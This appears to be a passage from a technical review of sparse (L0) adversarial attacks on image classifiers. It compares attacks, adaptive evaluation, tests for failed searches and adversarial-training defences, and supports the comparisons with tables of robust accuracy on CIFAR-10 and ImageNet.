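Comparing a targeted attack with an untargeted one on the same images shows which is better only if the targeted attack needs fewer changes. A targeted adversarial example is also an untargeted one, so the targeted attack has then done better at both tasks. If the untargeted attack needs fewer changes, it may only have had the easier task. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that papers proposing attacks usually report targeted results and papers proposing defences usually report untargeted ones, since each is the harder test of what the paper proposes. Comparing a number from one kind of paper with a number from the other can therefore make a defence look worse than it is.

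A white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack, so a black-box attack that needs fewer changes is the better choice for both kinds of attacker. A white-box attack that needs fewer changes may be useless to someone who can't compute gradients, unless its adversarial examples also fool other networks. Zhong and Liu altered 20 pixels to fool one CIFAR-10 network, then tested the altered images on a network of a different design. Images from one version of their white-box attack, Sparse-PGD, fooled the second network 43.9% of the time, compared with 28.4% for images from the black-box attack Sparse-RS.

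Attacks compared in the same study may still be minimising different quantities. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* scores attacks by the number of pixels changed, which may have hurt σ-zero on CIFAR-10 because it minimises the number of channels changed. The same mismatch did little harm on some ImageNet networks. On one of them, with up to 50 pixels changed, σ-zero left 6.9% of images unbroken, compared with 7.6% for sparse-AutoAttack, whose component attacks count pixels. Testing a version of σ-zero that minimises changed pixels would show how much the unit matters.

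### Running each attack at its best

Cinà and colleagues argue that published results are too optimistic and can favour one attack unfairly, because each new attack beats its predecessors under a different experimental setup, with different settings and a different number of calls to the network. Most researchers run older attacks with their published code and default settings. This seems fair because the original developers chose those settings, but the developers of a new attack have more reason to tune their own attack than its rivals.

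One remedy is to tune the rivals too. Zhong and Liu did this for Sparse-RS, and their tuned version outperformed the original.

Researchers can also tune an attack on images that are not in the final test. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* did this for its attack, GRS, comparing nine variants on two ImageNet networks. The best variant left 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points fewer images unbroken than an earlier version of the attack. On new images the gains were 2.3 and 2.8 points, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the tuning images. On three other networks the gains were only 0.9 to 1.6 points, which suggests that part of the benefit was specific to the networks used for tuning.

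It is also unclear how long an attack needs to run to be "at its best". Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-PGD was far ahead of Sparse-RS in runs of fewer than 1,000 iterations. After 10,000 iterations, Sparse-RS was ahead on networks trained to resist L∞ attacks and was still improving. Anyone who claims that one attack is better on a network therefore needs to say how much computation the attacks used.

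### Generalising to other networks

Tests on many networks, like the 18 settings used for GRS, can support a general ranking of attacks. But an attack that wins easily on one network can lose badly on another, as the next table shows for four CIFAR-10 networks and a budget of 20 pixels. The table gives robust accuracy as reported in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

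| Network | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, L∞-trained | 8.7% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| XCiT, L∞-trained | 9.7% | 14.2% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| ResNet-18, L2-trained | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18, trained against Sparse-PGD | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 58.0% |

The ranking of Sparse-RS and the projected version of Sparse-PGD reverses between the two L∞-trained networks, although both were trained to resist the same kind of attack. A study that tested only one of these networks could have found either attack better, depending on which network it used.

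Which attack wins is partly predictable. Sparse-PGD tended to win where the gradient correctly ranked the changed pixels by how much restoring each one would weaken the attack. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was at least 0.36 on the five CIFAR-10 networks where Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS, and at most 0.25 on the seven where it lost. It may therefore be more useful to say that Sparse-PGD is better on networks with informative gradients than to say that it is better in general. This pattern comes from only 12 networks and still needs testing on others.

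### When a defence stops the search

Even if all three premises are true and A is the better attack on most networks, a network that A fails to fool may not be robust. Its defence may have disabled A's search without removing any adversarial examples.

The linear model from the discussion of NP-hardness shows how this can happen. It outputs yes when 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ is at least 5, and all four inputs are 1. Suppose a "defence" first rounds every input to 0 or 1. A slight change to an input then no longer affects the total, so every derivative is zero and a gradient attack can't tell which inputs to change. But setting x₁ and x₂ to 0 still lowers the total from 10 to 3. The minimum distance is 2 with or without the defence, and a search that tries every single input and then every pair finds it in at most ten tests.

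The gradient attack that works best on the original model can do worse than a crude search on the defended model. Defensive distillation similarly stopped the saliency-map attack without making the network much harder to fool.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, using full knowledge of how the defence works. If the defenders then change their method, they need a new adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data.

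In the rounding example, an adaptive attacker can run the model with the defence in place but compute the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The derivatives are then 4, 3, 2 and 1 again, and the attacker can see which inputs to change. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Most had already been tested against adaptive attacks by their developers. No single attack would have worked against every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This is a strong argument against looking for one attack to test every defence.

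One of the 13 defences, proposed by Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, was designed specifically for L0 attacks. It aims to remove sparse changes by compressing the image. It describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, keeps only the strongest, and rebuilds the image from them. A few drastically changed pixels don't fit those patterns well, so the compression should remove most of their effect. A network trained on such rebuilt images then classifies the result.

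Bafna and colleagues tested the defence with the saliency-map attack and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, which had done best in the 2017 comparison. They reported more than 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels. According to Tramèr and colleagues, however, Bafna's team had created the adversarial examples on an undefended network and only then passed them through the defence, so the attacks could not account for the compression.

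Tramèr and colleagues connected the compression step to the network and ran the same Carlini-Wagner attack on the combination. They didn't need a new attack because every step was differentiable. The median number of changed pixels was 14.8, so the network was wrong on at least half of the attacked images at 15 pixels. Its developers had reported over 75% accuracy at 55 pixels.

Tramèr and colleagues compare their result of 14.8 pixels with 15 for an undefended network and see no meaningful difference. That comparison is less certain than the failure of the original claim. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 averages on MNIST were 8.5 pixels for the easiest target and 16 for a random one, and the new attack was untargeted, which is closer to the easiest-target case. The defence may therefore have made the network somewhat harder to fool, but far less than its developers believed.

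### Tests for a failed search

Researchers can automatically check for signs of some failures. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) propose six tests for gradient attacks, each with a remedy.

| Problem | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty step with a smooth one when computing gradients |
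| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average over random variations |
| Discarded success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails | Keep the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Run more steps or adjust their size |
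| Failed transfer | The image fools a substitute model but not the defended one | Attack the complete defence |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when it may change the image as much as it likes | Change the loss function |

The last test would have caught the faulty runs of the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack in Croce and Hein's MNIST comparison. Those runs failed on some images even though the attack had no limit on the number of changes.

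Pintor and colleagues applied their tests to seven defences that other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed. Robust accuracy ranged from 32% to 95% under the original attacks and from 0% to 9% under the repaired ones. For one defence, an ensemble of networks, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. These experiments used 100 images per defence and limited the L∞ distance, but most of the tests apply equally to L0 attacks.

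A useful extra check for L0 is to raise the budget and see whether robust accuracy falls. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the following results for a CIFAR-10 network trained against Sparse-PGD.

| Budget in pixels | Robust accuracy under Sparse-PGD, projected | Robust accuracy under Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 77.8% | 47.2% |
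| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% |

The Sparse-RS results show that the network is much easier to fool with 30 pixels than with 5. Under Sparse-PGD, the same sixfold increase in budget lowers robust accuracy by only 8.4 points, which could be mistaken for excellent robustness. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, it suggests that the gradients are misleading, and RobustBench flags such results as potentially flawed.

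Passing all these tests doesn't prove that a network is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which can find known faults but can't show that a program has none.

### Robust accuracy after training

Zhong and Liu designed sparse-AutoAttack to reduce dependence on any single attack. It runs the two versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, trying each only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break.

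They used it to test several kinds of adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples that an attack creates during training. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels. Where there are several networks, it gives the lowest and highest values.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, Sparse-RS | Robust accuracy, better version of Sparse-PGD | Robust accuracy, sparse-AutoAttack |
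|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞, four networks | 84.6–92.4% | 6.1–8.5% | 9.0–9.9% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2, four networks | 89.8–95.2% | 10.5–18.8% | 5.8–15.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1, two networks | 76.2–80.7% | 24.6–25.0% | 17.9–18.1% | 16.8–16.9% |
| L0 with PGD-L0, two networks | 77.5–90.0% | 2.9–4.9% | 9.9–27.3% | 2.4–4.5% |
| L0 with Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5% | 36.2% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
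| L0 with Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 61.8% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

Training with a weak L0 attack can make a network resist that attack without making it robust. The two networks trained with PGD-L0 had robust accuracies of 56.0% and 61.1% under PGD-L0, but 2.4% and 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack, lower than for any of the L∞-trained networks.

Zhong and Liu's own methods did much better. Both run Sparse-PGD for 20 steps to create each batch of training examples, and both allow more changed pixels in training than in the test. One of them, sTRADES, also trains the network to give similar answers for the original and altered images.

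### Whether resisting the L2 attack is enough

Carlini and Wagner advise defenders to establish robustness against L2 changes, arguing that a defence that prevents their L2 attack will also prevent their other attacks. This is true of their L0 attack in a narrow sense, because the L0 attack fails whenever its first run of the L2 attack fails. But that first run has no distance limit, so its failure would indicate a faulty search rather than a robust network.

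Defenders usually say they have prevented an L2 attack when the network resists all changes up to some L2 distance. This gives very little protection against sparse changes. Each value can change by at most 1, so changing *k* values produces an L2 distance of at most √*k*. Twenty colour pixels have 60 values, so to rule out every possible change to them by an L2 limit alone, the network would have to resist L2 distances up to √60, or about 7.7.

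The L2-trained networks in the table were trained to resist L2 distances up to 0.5, and changing one channel value from 0 to 1 exceeds that. Their robust accuracy against 20-pixel changes is 4.9% to 14.1%. This confirms that the advice is unsafe for L0, so defenders need to test L0 robustness separately.

### Newer results on L0 training

Zhong and Liu's two methods were still the most effective defences of this kind in 2025, but they need a lot of computation because they use 20 attack steps. Cutting these to one step made training unstable and sharply reduced robustness. A network trained against such a weak attack can learn to resist only that attack, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting.

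In February 2026, *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* reported that two attacks generally changed more input values on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. The paper concludes that adversarial training helps particularly against sparse changes. Modas and colleagues had earlier found that it helped only slightly against SparseFool. None of these attacks minimises L0 distance directly, so a higher number of changes may be partly due to a less efficient search.

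Stronger evidence came in November 2026, when the sTRADES network's robust accuracy was 58.0% under GRS, compared with 61.3% under sparse-AutoAttack. This comparison used a different selection of test images from the one in the table. An earlier version of GRS, run for 23,000 steps, lowered the accuracy to 55.3%. The network is still much harder for these attacks to fool than the L∞-trained and L2-trained ones, but its measured robustness depends on the attack and how long it runs.

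Zhong and Liu's experiments with patches suggest that the true figure is even lower. They also attacked their networks with a version of sparse-AutoAttack that chooses where to place a few square patches and can only change pixels inside them.

| Network | Pixels allowed anywhere | Robust accuracy | Patches allowed | Most pixels in the patches | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 61.7% | Two of 3 × 3 | 18 | 46.7% |
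| sAT, ImageNet subset | 200 | 61.2% | Two of 10 × 10 | 200 | 10.0% |

Two 3 × 3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, so every adversarial example made with them also meets the 20-pixel limit. An attack that may change any 20 pixels should therefore do at least as well. The same applies to the two larger patches and the 200-pixel limit. Zhong and Liu explain the low accuracy under patch attacks as a weakness against an unfamiliar type of change, but the L0 limits already allow these changes. If both attacks were run on the same networks, as the matching accuracies without attack suggest, the networks' true robust accuracy is at most 46.7% and 10.0%, far below the figures from the general L0 attack.

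The general attack probably missed these examples because it has far more possibilities to search. A CIFAR-10 image has about 400,000 pairs of positions for two 3 × 3 patches, but about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels. Random sets of pixels are almost always scattered, and these networks had trained on the scattered changes that Sparse-PGD tends to find. Adding the patch attack to sparse-AutoAttack would correct both figures, although the new ones would still be upper bounds on robust accuracy.
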